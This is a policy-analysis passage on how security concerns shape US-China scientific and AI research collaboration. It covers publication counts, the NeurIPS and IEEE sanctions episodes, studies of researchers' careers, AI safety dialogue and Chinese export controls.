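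Some legislators want to apply the partner test to every federal agency. The SAFE Research Act, which had not become law by early December 2026, would deny federal money for any project to scientists who had worked with anyone affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" in the previous five years. COGR, an association of American research universities, notes that co-authoring a paper or advising a doctoral student would count. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, has proposed a milder ban that would only cover using federal research funds for work with institutions on government lists.

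Congress rejected a draft amendment to the 2026 defence bill on tracking researchers. According to Mayer Brown's lawyers, it would have required universities to track some researchers on Pentagon projects after they left, and to report those who went to work with foreign entities of concern.

### What the paper counts show

Supporters of these measures rely heavily on counts of joint publications. The most careful count is in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026), written for the Center for Research Security & Integrity, a non-profit organisation that favours tighter rules. The study covers only laboratories that China itself designates as national defence laboratories. Most of these drop the word "defence" from their English names, so the researchers collected every variant of the names in both languages. They then searched for papers published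 between January 2019 and July 2025 that had at least one author from these laboratories and one from an American institution, and checked which papers acknowledged federal funding.

The researchers found nearly 1,800 papers involving 45 laboratories. About a third involved just three of the laboratories, which work on materials for military aerospace. The acknowledgements in 313 papers credited American federal funding, and the researchers traced at least $943.5 million to the American side of the work, nearly 72 per cent of it from the National Science Foundation.

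The dollar figure is the amount that agencies gave to American institutions, not to China, and it averages about $3 million for each of the 313 papers. One grant commonly supports many papers, so the joint work probably cost much less. The number of papers is more reliable and hard to dismiss. Whatever one thinks of Chinese universities in general, a national defence laboratory is an odd partner for research paid for by American taxpayers, and an internet search would often have shown that the partner was one.

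The private intelligence company Strider Technologies used a wider definition, covering any Chinese research institute affiliated with the military. AP reports that Strider found more than 3,500 joint papers in science and engineering in 2019 and nearly 2,500 in 2024. Strider's analysts stress that the level remains high, but the number fell by roughly 30 per cent after the first of the new rules came in.

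Stoff had earlier counted about 27,000 papers written over six years with Chinese institutions that are part of the military or support defence research. That is about 4,400 a year, against about 270 a year in the study of defence laboratories. The yearly count therefore varies about sixteenfold depending on what counts as a military partner. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages almost any technical university to help the armed forces, so there is no obvious limit on which institutions to include.

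A co-authored paper shows that people who listed two different institutions put their names to the same results. It doesn't show who supplied the important idea or whether they ever shared a laboratory. COGR adds that an address may be out of date, as when a student finishes a project in Ohio, goes home, and lists a new employer. The count also starts two years before NSPM-33, so many of the papers describe work done before universities had new rules to follow. COGR also points out that one of the three researchers is a lead investigator for the House committee that wants the restrictions, though this doesn't make the count wrong. Stoff and his colleagues accept that co-authorships are "snapshots in time" that reveal little about the nature of a partnership.

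Published results are a poor measure of what China gained, because anyone can read them. Working together also passes on knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to make a difficult instrument work. Any dangerous transfer probably involves this kind of knowledge. To demonstrate one, an investigator would need to find a Chinese weapons project that used a joint result, then show that the Chinese co-author learned something from the Americans that a reader of the paper could not. Stoff and colleagues offer case studies of particular partnerships, which are better evidence than the totals. But evidence that a partner builds weapons does not show that an American helped improve them.

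### The case for staying open

Some defenders of openness think existing rules are enough. Abigail Coplin, a sociologist at Vassar College, told AP that these rules already protect classified and sensitive work, that the United States also learns from open research, and that new restrictions could drive talented people away. Shih and Wagner report that papers by American and Chinese researchers working together are cited more than papers by either country's researchers alone, and that China's share of the world's scientific papers rose from less than 2 per cent in 1990 to 25 per cent in 2023. American scientists therefore lose much more by ending work with Chinese researchers now than they did by avoiding Soviet ones in 1985.

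China's rise also weakens the old case for openness. The Corson panel found that universities leaked little to the Soviet Union, but few Soviet scientists worked in American laboratories. By 2019 about 370,000 Chinese students were enrolled in the United States, so the panel's finding may not apply to China. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which Moolenaar chairs, argues that openness rests on mutual trust and that such trust is impossible with institutions that serve the goals of a one-party state.

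The two sides disagree mainly about who is helping whom. A joint project mostly benefits China if American laboratories are well ahead, but if the two countries are level, ending it harms both. The answer surely differs between fields, and in AI Chinese researchers have plenty to teach. Shih and Wagner add that security agencies, whose job is to look for threats, are badly placed to notice discoveries that were never made because two researchers never met.

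### NeurIPS and the sanctions list

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, went further than the American government had asked. A foundation based in California runs NeurIPS, which is among the most prestigious AI conferences. In 2025 researchers in China presented more papers there than those in the United States, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

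On 23 March the organisers published a handbook for authors with a new clause. They wrote that American law forbade them to provide "services", including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so they couldn't accept papers from those institutions. They linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that enforces sanctions.

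The tool covers several lists with very different legal effects. Americans may not do business with anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which includes terrorists and drug traffickers. Another list names companies that the US government links to China's military and surveillance industries, among them Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the affair, explains that this second list only stops Americans from trading the companies' securities, not from reviewing their papers. The clause treated both lists alike, so it shut out Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference. It didn't cover most blacklisted Chinese universities, because they are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which the Treasury's tool doesn't search.

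On 25 March the China Computer Federation objected, asking Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers for NeurIPS and threatening to remove it from its list of recommended conferences. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call the next day, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science professionals, stopped funding travel to the conference. It also said it would no longer count papers accepted there as qualifying work for its programmes, Reuters reported.

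Some of the protest came from outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, announced that she would not review for NeurIPS that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

Later on 27 March the organisers backed down. NeurIPS (2026) said that the handbook had linked to a tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and apologised. The revised clause bars only SDNs and people or institutions affiliated with them, though it wrongly places OFAC in the State Department.

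No official had asked for the wider ban or claimed that a Huawei paper on machine learning threatened anyone's survival. Lawyers and organisers extended a security rule through a web link, which is close to what Huysmans meant by "little security nothings". They probably feared penalties, since a foundation can face heavy fines for breaking sanctions law but breaks no law by turning away too many authors.

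The organisers had overlooked the thousands of volunteers they depended on to write and review the conference's papers, who could stop the rule from working by staying away. These volunteers were an enabling audience in the sense Balzacq and his colleagues describe, although nobody had tried to persuade them of anything. The 30 universities in the Pentagon's audits also went beyond their legal duty, but their money came from the government that wanted the ties cut, and no comparable group could make them reconsider.

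The effect of the Chinese boycott is less clear. NeurIPS says it made the change because it discovered a mistake, and the mistake was real. Baptista reported for Reuters that the reversal came soon after CAST's announcement. The boycott most likely made the organisers check the law quickly, and the law then allowed them to retreat without penalty. They kept the part of the rule that they believed the law required.

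### The precedent from 2019

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York-based professional body that publishes many computing journals, had made much the same mistake in May 2019, after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. According to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* (2019), it told journal editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers because it believed export rules barred them from activities "not generally open to the public", including parts of peer review. Huawei's staff could still submit papers. The China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's publishing arm the day after the ban became public.

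IEEE lifted the ban within days, on 2 June. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) explained that the organisation had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from legal risk and had also asked the government what the rules meant. The government answered that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing, according to SCMP's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees* (2019).

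IEEE had that answer to rely on, whereas NeurIPS narrowed its clause based on its own reading of sanctions law. The law is unclear even about the narrower clause. In 2004 the Treasury let IEEE's journals go on reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Cuba and other embargoed countries, but no court has decided whether reviewing a paper for someone on the SDN list is a forbidden service. NeurIPS could therefore widen the clause again if its lawyers read the law more cautiously.

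CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. A former NeurIPS area chair, one of the senior volunteers who oversee reviewing, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers in 2026 because they feared their Chinese institutions would now consider submitting "politically incorrect".

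## What has the security framing done to joint research?

Scientists who decide not to submit a paper or apply to an American university usually leave no record of it. To measure such losses, researchers have to estimate what those scientists would have done if the United States and China had stayed on better terms. Studies that attempt this have found harm, mostly to people working in the United States. Studies that count joint papers have often found growth, which is compatible with that harm.

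### Students and scientists in the United States

The most thorough estimate comes from *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), which uses academics' CVs and publication records up to 2019. It dates the start of the tensions to 2016, when Donald Trump campaigned for president and described China as a threat. The paper uses a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much one group changed and subtracts the change in a group that the tensions should not have affected. A before-and-after comparison of Chinese students alone would not isolate the effect of the tensions, because Chinese universities were improving anyway and American ones may have been losing their appeal to everybody.

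Suppose that the share of ethnically Chinese doctoral students who went to American universities fell from 27 per cent before 2016 to 24 per cent afterwards, while the share of all other students rose from 23 to 23.5 per cent. The method assumes that without the tensions both shares would have risen by half a point, so the estimated effect is −3 − 0.5, or −3.5 points. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they found that the two shares moved in parallel in earlier years.

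Flynn and colleagues estimate that ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enrol in American doctoral programmes. Their sample was 129,223 people who began doctorates in science, engineering or health between 2008 and 2019 and posted their CVs on ORCID, a website for academics. Software guessed from their names who was ethnically Chinese. About 24 per cent of the whole sample enrolled in the United States, so the estimate amounts to a fall of roughly 15 per cent. Among students from top-ranked universities, the fall was 5.7 points. Enrolment in other English-speaking countries rose, but enrolment in China did not, which suggests that students were avoiding the United States rather than choosing to stay at home. Flynn and colleagues calculate that American doctoral programmes lost about 5,760 Chinese students in four years.

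One study of scientists already working in the United States matched 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers with 228,139 others whose earlier careers looked similar. After 2016, the ethnically Chinese researchers published about 8 per cent fewer papers relative to the others, and about 11 per cent fewer in American journals. They also stopped publishing altogether at a 10 per cent higher rate.

After 2016, researchers in China cited American work less relative to British work, and the drop was greater for recent and influential papers. Yet those who had relied most on American science showed no significant loss of output. American teams went on citing Chinese papers about as often as before. Up to 2019, then, the measurable loss of papers was in laboratories in the United States.

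The estimates have some weaknesses. People who post their CVs on ORCID tend to publish more than those who don't. The comparison with other students can also overstate how many Chinese students stayed away, because when one turns down a place in an American laboratory, it may go to someone in the comparison group. The study covers all of science and engineering, with no separate result for AI.

### Scientists who changed topics

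Gang Chen, the MIT engineer whose prosecution was dropped in 2022, moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, asked how many other scientists had also changed topics. They matched 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 whose foreign partners were all outside China. To detect a change of topic, they compared the journals cited in each scientist's new papers with those cited in the scientist's earlier work.

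After 2019, scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5 per cent less federal research money a year, relative to the comparison group. They also moved further from their old research topics. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of them were still publishing, against 95 per cent of the comparison group. People of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of the scientists with Chinese partners but 64 per cent of those who stopped publishing.

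Scientists who changed topics lost less money than those who didn't, but changing topics did not significantly protect scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronics, changing topics was associated with even larger losses.

It is unclear whether changing topics protected anyone. A scientist with a large laboratory and a strong reputation can change direction more easily, and would probably have kept more grants anyway. The pandemic also makes the main result harder to interpret. China kept its borders largely closed from 2020 until early 2023, so scientists with partners there lost visits and joint experiments for reasons unrelated to security policy. That may explain some of the lost papers, but it doesn't explain as well why federal funding fell by more than funding from all sources, which fell by 10.8 per cent.

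The only evidence for computer science comes from a single point in time. Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, profiled 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 American universities and found that nearly half had started their faculty careers within the previous seven years. Wang concludes that the tensions have driven out older colleagues. That may be right, but rapid hiring would produce the same pattern, and the study has no comparison group of other professors.

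### A falling share of a growing total

Suppose a Chinese university publishes 100 papers in 2018, 25 of them with foreign co-authors, and 250 papers in 2025, 45 of them with foreign co-authors. Joint papers have risen by 80 per cent, but their share has fallen from 25 to 18 per cent because papers without foreign co-authors rose faster, from 75 to 205. A newspaper could truthfully report that the university's foreign collaboration was growing or that it was declining, depending on which measure it used.

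China as a whole shows much the same pattern as this university. According to *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026), China's scientific output grew from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, while papers by authors in China alone grew from about 464,000 to 1.08 million. Subtracting the second set of figures from the first gives roughly 140,000 papers with foreign co-authors in 2018 and 230,000 in 2025. Their share of the total fell from 23 to 18 per cent. Wagner describes international collaboration as growing "at a very low rate", but her totals imply that it rose by nearly two-thirds.

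Wagner argues that the share of China's papers written with foreign partners fell because Chinese science grew much faster than the supply of those partners, and that people who see a retreat under political pressure are misreading the decline. To keep the share at 23 per cent, China would have needed about 300,000 joint papers in 2025.

She also compared fields, and between 2018 and 2022 the share fell in all 20 that she could analyse. It fell by 2.7 points in engineering and 17.3 points in psychology, and it also fell relatively little in computer science, physics and materials science. If security rules were the main cause, the share should have fallen most in subjects with military uses. She argues that researchers put up with the extra trouble when a partner is valuable and let weaker partnerships go. If she is right, the rules mostly ended the collaborations that officials were least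 worried about.

But this comparison can't show that security policy had little effect. Wagner counted China's collaboration with the whole world, not only with the United States. If a computer scientist in Beijing replaced a partner in California with one in Singapore, the share would stay the same. Fields also began with different shares, and a field that starts high can fall further. Wagner says that she can't isolate the effect of a policy and that partnerships that never formed don't appear in the data.

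Politics can reduce joint research even when the number of joint papers rises. The invented university might have published 60 joint papers in 2025 if relations had been better. In that case, politics prevented 15 papers even though the total went up. So Wagner's counts don't contradict the losses that Flynn and colleagues found.

Wagner looked for subtler effects in the wording of computer science papers. In small samples from before and after 2018, the term "facial recognition" disappeared from papers with Chinese authors, and "jamming" became half as common in them while rising almost fivefold worldwide. Words such as "agriculture" and "sustainability" rose much faster in the Chinese papers than elsewhere. She suggests that researchers were describing their work in safer terms, a form of desecuritisation. But "drone" rose more than sevenfold in the same papers, and military terms as a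 group rose faster in them than worldwide. Researchers trying to avoid attention would be unlikely to write more about drones, so changes in what Chinese computer scientists study seem at least as likely an explanation.

### Joint papers in AI

American officials have treated AI as a sensitive technology since 2018, so the effects of the security framing should be clear in AI research. Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), recorded a roughly fourfold rise in joint American and Chinese AI papers from 2010 to 2021. The number still grew between 2020 and 2021, though by only 2.1 per cent, the slowest rate since 2010. Commentators often say that collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019, but these figures make that date doubtful for AI as a whole. Strider's count of papers written with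 Chinese institutes linked to the military did fall after 2019.

Li, Jin and colleagues studied 106,622 papers from leading AI conferences. In computer vision, the proportion of papers with authors in more than one country reached 40 per cent in 2020–24, its highest level. In machine learning, the proportion dropped sharply. Collaborations between American and Chinese authors made up only about 8 per cent of international collaborations in machine learning, against about 12 per cent across all the subfields. The researchers suspect that worsening relations between the two countries caused the drop. It is hard to see why those relations would reduce collaboration in machine learning but not in computer vision, which has more obvious uses in surveillance. Collaboration between universities and companies also dropped in machine learning in the same years, to about 11 per cent of papers. Missing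 information about where authors worked could produce both drops, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

A more careful study, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026), suggests that the two countries began to separate long before anyone treated their joint research as a threat. It examined 1.99 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 to test whether countries worked together more or less than their size would predict. In 2021, for instance, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but those were 5 per cent of Italy's joint papers and 15 per cent of Tunisia's. The study compared the number of papers each pair of countries wrote together with the number in random versions of the world's collaboration network, which kept each country's total of joint papers and its number of partners about the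 same.

American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together, but from 2000 onwards the total fell further below the expected level. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern. Because the decline relative to expectations began in 2000, the controls and prosecutions of 2018 can't have started it, and rivalry may not have either. Gallo and colleagues found that most of the largest producers of AI research were drifting apart, including France, Germany and Italy, which are not strategic rivals. Countries that produce a lot of research may need each other less as their output grows.

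Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while South Korea, Singapore and India did the reverse. France, Japan and Canada moved closer to both.

Supporters of joint research often point out that it is more influential. *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (2024) cites a study that found this in AI, *China and the U.S. Produce more Impactful AI Research when Collaborating Together*. Wagner's figures show a similar pattern across all sciences. From 2018 to 2022, China's internationally co-authored papers received 1.72 to 1.86 times the world average of citations for their field and year, while its purely domestic papers started below average and only recently reached it.

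The gap in citations is hard to interpret because researchers don't choose foreign partners at random. A well-known professor with a large grant finds collaborators abroad more easily, and would attract many citations without them. A paper with authors in two countries also has two sets of colleagues likely to read and cite it. A fairer test would compare papers by the same researcher with and without a partner in the other country. If governments cut off collaboration, the loss in quality would probably be smaller than the raw gap in citations.

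### Joint work on AI safety

Some researchers think rivals should cooperate on making AI safe even if they compete in everything else, since an accident in one country could harm the other. In the early 1960s, the United States similarly shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. But safety research can help a competitor. For example, developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots both better behaved and more useful.

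Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the danger of joint research depends on the topic. For four kinds of work, they ask whether a project would make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

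| Kind of work | Example | What cooperation could reveal or strengthen | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing a developer used to train a model | Details of chips and data-centre security | Better suited |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | Little, if both sides already know the methods | Better suited |
| Infrastructure | A joint computing cluster for safety research | Computing power that a partner could misuse | Harder |
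| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | A country's weak points, and ways of getting more from a model | Harder |

Verification is the most valuable of these and perhaps the least comfortable. Two governments are more likely to trust a method for checking an agreement if their scientists developed it together, as American and Soviet scientists did with nuclear tests. But some methods would require engineers to share detailed knowledge of AI chips, which Washington has spent years trying to keep from China. Shared protocols are safer largely because neither side learns much from the other. Bucknall and colleagues ranked each kind of work by its risks and did not try to measure its benefits.

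The Pentagon can't fund joint research with a partner whose university is on the Section 1286 list, even if the work is ranked among the safest.

American and Chinese researchers worked together on AI safety before the latest restrictions. From 2017 to at least 2022, American AI safety researchers wrote more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, though most of their papers had no foreign co-authors. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. This growth makes Chinese researchers more useful as partners, but it is not evidence that Americans were working with them.

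Official contact resumed in 2026. The two governments had met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI talks then stopped for about two years. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not make it formal, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue existed and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents.

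Accounts differ on the outcome of the summit that followed in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that it ended without a formal AI agreement. China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the White House described the outcome similarly, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both accounts may be accurate if the leaders agreed on the idea and left the details for later. In early November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

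An incident channel fits the advice of Bucknall and colleagues fairly well, since it mainly requires a common definition and a procedure. Exchanging ways to test models is more sensitive, because a good test of dangerous abilities may also show a rival how to bring them out. In both cases, officials would be telling each other about work that each country does separately, so neither activity is joint research.

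The two governments may also have little information to share through the channel. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, so Washington may not know about an incident it should warn Beijing of. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI, and none specialises in its safety.

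### Policy, fear or China's growth?

China's growth, which was under way before 2018, is the best explanation for the falling share of joint papers, because it also accounts for the decline in subjects with no military use. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that Chinese authors wrote more than 70 per cent of China's AI papers without foreign partners and fewer than 12 per cent with Americans. But China's growth can't easily explain why ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States published less than their colleagues, or why students who avoided American universities went to other English-speaking countries.

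Flynn and colleagues attribute most of those losses to fear rather than to formal rules. Their best evidence comes from people whom no rule targeted. Enrolment in American doctoral programmes fell by 3.9 points among ethnically Chinese students who had studied in China, but also by 2.3 points among those who had not. Researchers with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, many of whom probably grew up in America, published about 5 per cent fewer papers. Enrolment fell by 3.5 points at universities in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic-leaning ones, although the same federal visa rules applied in both. In one survey they cite, 72 per cent of scientists of Chinese descent in the United States said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

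They also argue from timing, since the decline began in 2016 and most of the formal measures came in 2018. That is too early for the new rules to have started the decline, but it is rather early for Trump's campaign as well. Students who started a doctorate in autumn 2016 had mostly applied the winter before, when Trump had not yet won his party's nomination, and papers published that year reported earlier work. The continued fall through 2019 fits either explanation.

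The loss of federal grants after 2019 is the effect most likely to have come directly from policy, because the government decides who receives them. But Li, Ma and colleagues could not separate applications that agencies refused from applications that scientists never sent. The effects of policy are also hard to separate from those of fear. The Justice Department brought only 77 cases under the China Initiative, by the count that Flynn and colleagues use, but thousands of scientists could read about them and decide to be careful. This resembles Didier Bigo's account of security as the spread of unease. Theories based on an audience's consent would not account for it, because nobody asked these scientists to accept anything.

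The Pentagon's audits of August 2026 may allow a better test, because they covered 30 universities and left out many similar ones. Researchers could compare joint papers, grant applications and foreign enrolment at both groups before and after the audits. They would have to account for how officials chose the 30, probably in part for their links to China, and wait a year or two for the papers to appear.

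## How have China and third countries answered?

China's government rejects the American claim that Chinese progress in AI is dangerous, and says the danger is relying on technology that a foreign government can withhold. Countries that make chipmaking machines or host data centres have had to respond to both claims, and some have obeyed American rules without agreeing with the reasons for them.

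### What China's leaders say is in danger

In 2014 Xi Jinping introduced a "holistic" concept of national security. It covers military defence, the economy, culture, science, the environment and, above all, political security, which in practice means the Communist Party's hold on power. Most issues therefore already count as security matters, so a Chinese leader who warns about one of them is mainly telling officials to prioritise it. The Copenhagen School, by contrast, assumed that a speaker moves an issue out of ordinary politics by calling it a security matter.

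In *Küresel Teknoloji Liderliği Rekabetinde Yarı İletkenler*, Yıldız (2026) compared how the American and Chinese governments talk about semiconductors. Both present the state or the nation as in danger. American officials name China as the threat, while Chinese leaders usually avoid naming the United States and warn about dependence on foreign technology. Xi called this dependence the "greatest hidden danger" as early as 2016. He later told the Chinese Academy of Sciences that innovation had become the "main battlefield" of international competition. At the Party Congress in October 2022, he described China's technological weakness as a bottleneck and demanded self-reliance.

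China has restricted what it sells to a rival it fears. It has also changed what its own companies buy, as a government has to when it fears dependence on foreign suppliers.

China's main legal tool for restricting exports is the Export Control Law of 2020. A 2026 study by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, describes it as the country's first comprehensive export control law. China's earlier controls, from the 1990s, mostly aimed to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The 2020 law cites the holistic concept of national security, "national interests" and the joint pursuit of security and development, but doesn't define these terms. Exporters must judge for themselves whether an unlisted product might need a licence, and the law also applies to people and companies abroad.

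In November 2026 the Chinese Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security, in remarks published in Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). The complaint is weaker because China's own concept of national security lacks clear limits.

### Whom does a Chinese leader have to persuade?

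Stritzel asked whether a theory built on persuasion fits a dictatorship. Xi doesn't need to win a contested vote, and the public can't remove him. But he depends on ministries, provincial governments, state banks, scientists and company managers, who can carry out an order slowly, badly or only on paper. In earlier work on China, Vuori argued that authoritarian leaders also have to justify themselves to someone, and that they use security claims to discipline their own ranks as well as to win consent.

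The theory therefore needs a different test of acceptance for China. A leader's warning to party bodies is more like an instruction than a request, so applause at a congress shows very little. What listeners then do with their budgets, staff and purchases is better evidence. Private companies' responses are the most revealing, because these companies often lose money by obeying.

Judging by their chip orders, China's technology companies had not accepted Xi's warning about dependence ten years after he gave it. According to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*, they had more than two million Nvidia H200s on order in January 2026 at about $27,000 each. Those orders come to about $54 billion. Officials found scientists easier to influence. For example, they backed the boycott of NeurIPS by withholding travel money and professional credit.

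### From gallium to Manus

China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023. Makers of chips and optical equipment use both metals, and China produced 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. The Commerce Ministry said the licences would protect national security and applied them to every country. On 3 December 2024, only for American buyers, it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamonds, along with sales of any dual-use item to the American military. BIS had tightened its own chip controls the day before, and observers widely saw the ban as retaliation, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

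Rare earths gave China more leverage. These 17 metals are used in electric motors, wind turbines and missile guidance. In 2024, China refined 91 per cent of the world's supply of those used in magnets, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made from them.

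On 9 October 2025 China copied the American practice of regulating goods made abroad. Under the rules described in Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, a foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to export certain products if more than 0.1 per cent of their content was Chinese rare-earth material, or if their maker had used Chinese mining or refining technology. If a Japanese factory sold $100,000 of magnets to a German customer, the Chinese rule would have applied once they contained more than $100 of Chinese material, while the usual American threshold for American parts would be $25,000. Chinese officials would also have refused every application from a foreign military user.

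The October rules lasted less than a month. After Xi and Trump met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the rules for a year, along with the ban on selling gallium and the other materials to American buyers. The United States suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, as Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains. In November 2026 China extended its two suspensions to 10 and 27 January 2027. The April licensing system and the ban on supplying the American military stayed in force throughout. Qiao-Franco and colleagues observe that a licensing system lets Beijing present each licence as a favour to a country it wants to court.

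With AI chips, Chinese officials instead restricted imports, mostly by word of mouth. Asia Financial reports that they had in effect blocked sales of the H20 from about August 2025. In January 2026, the same week BIS published its rule on the H200, they summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. They also told customs officers not to let it in. They gave no reasons, so the episode is hard to classify even under Floyd's loose test, where an internal instruction can serve as the justification.

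Chinese officials reportedly considered making every buyer of Nvidia chips buy Chinese ones as well, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). They also planned to keep the H200 out of the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure because of security concerns. The purchase requirement would protect Huawei's sales, while the restrictions on use suggest a fear of sabotage or spying. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by July 2026 officials were prepared to let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to run the finished models on Chinese chips. Chinese chips are better at running models than at training them, so this plan would allow imports roughly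 where the domestic industry could least replace them.

Chinese authorities treated the founders of Manus more harshly. Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), began in China in 2022 and later moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Prosecutors brought no charges.

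On 27 April the agency ordered Meta and Manus to undo the sale. In the statements collected in Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, officials said only that they were applying the law and didn't explain what harm the sale would do. Tencent and other earlier investors agreed to buy Manus back at about the price Meta had paid, and Manus became independent again on 1 September. By August Beijing was planning to let the founders travel and was considering adding AI agents to its export control list, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*.

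Qiao-Franco and colleagues link the case to Chinese officials' worry about selling "young crops", promising companies that foreigners buy before they mature. This worry is more about China's future industry than its army. It resembles Washington's wish to preserve a technological lead, except that Chinese officials could act on it by keeping two people in the country.

### Is this a spiral?

In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make a rival less safe. The rival can't be sure the steps are defensive, so it takes precautions, which look like proof of hostility to the first state. Both may end up worse off even though neither wanted a conflict. Copeland's trade-security spiral is a version of this in which the precautions are cuts in trade.

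If American and Chinese controls form such a spiral, China's steps should follow American ones, come from fear and be ones it would not otherwise have taken. An American concession should also reduce tensions.

| American step | Chinese step | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei put on the Entity List, May 2019 | Plan for an "unreliable entity" list of foreign companies, May 2019 | About two weeks |
| Pressure to sell TikTok, August 2020 | AI technologies added to the list of restricted exports, August 2020 | Weeks |
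| Controls on AI chips, October 2022 | Licences for gallium and germanium, August 2023 | Ten months |
| Tighter chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium and other materials to the United States | One day |
| Tariffs on most countries, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Two days |
| Entity List extended to subsidiaries, 29 September 2025 | Rare-earth rules for goods made abroad | Ten days |
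| H200 sales allowed, January 2026 | Companies told not to buy the H200 | Same week |
| Limits on rented computing, 16 November 2026 | Suspension of the ban on gallium and other materials extended | Eight days |

The timing and content of China's export controls until late 2025 point strongly to retaliation. The October 2025 rules copied the American controls on foreign-made products and the new American provision on companies half owned by a company on an export control list. Qiao-Franco and colleagues attribute the past decade's growth in Chinese export control law almost entirely to tension with the United States and, to a lesser degree, its allies.

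Retaliation isn't necessarily a sign of fear. Refusing to sell rare earths doesn't get China more chips. It helps China only by penalizing Washington for its own restrictions, and China suspended most of the rules once it had a deal. China introduced the April 2025 licences in response to a tariff rather than a military threat. Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect explains these measures better than a security dilemma does, because each government was exploiting its control of a supply that the other couldn't quickly replace.

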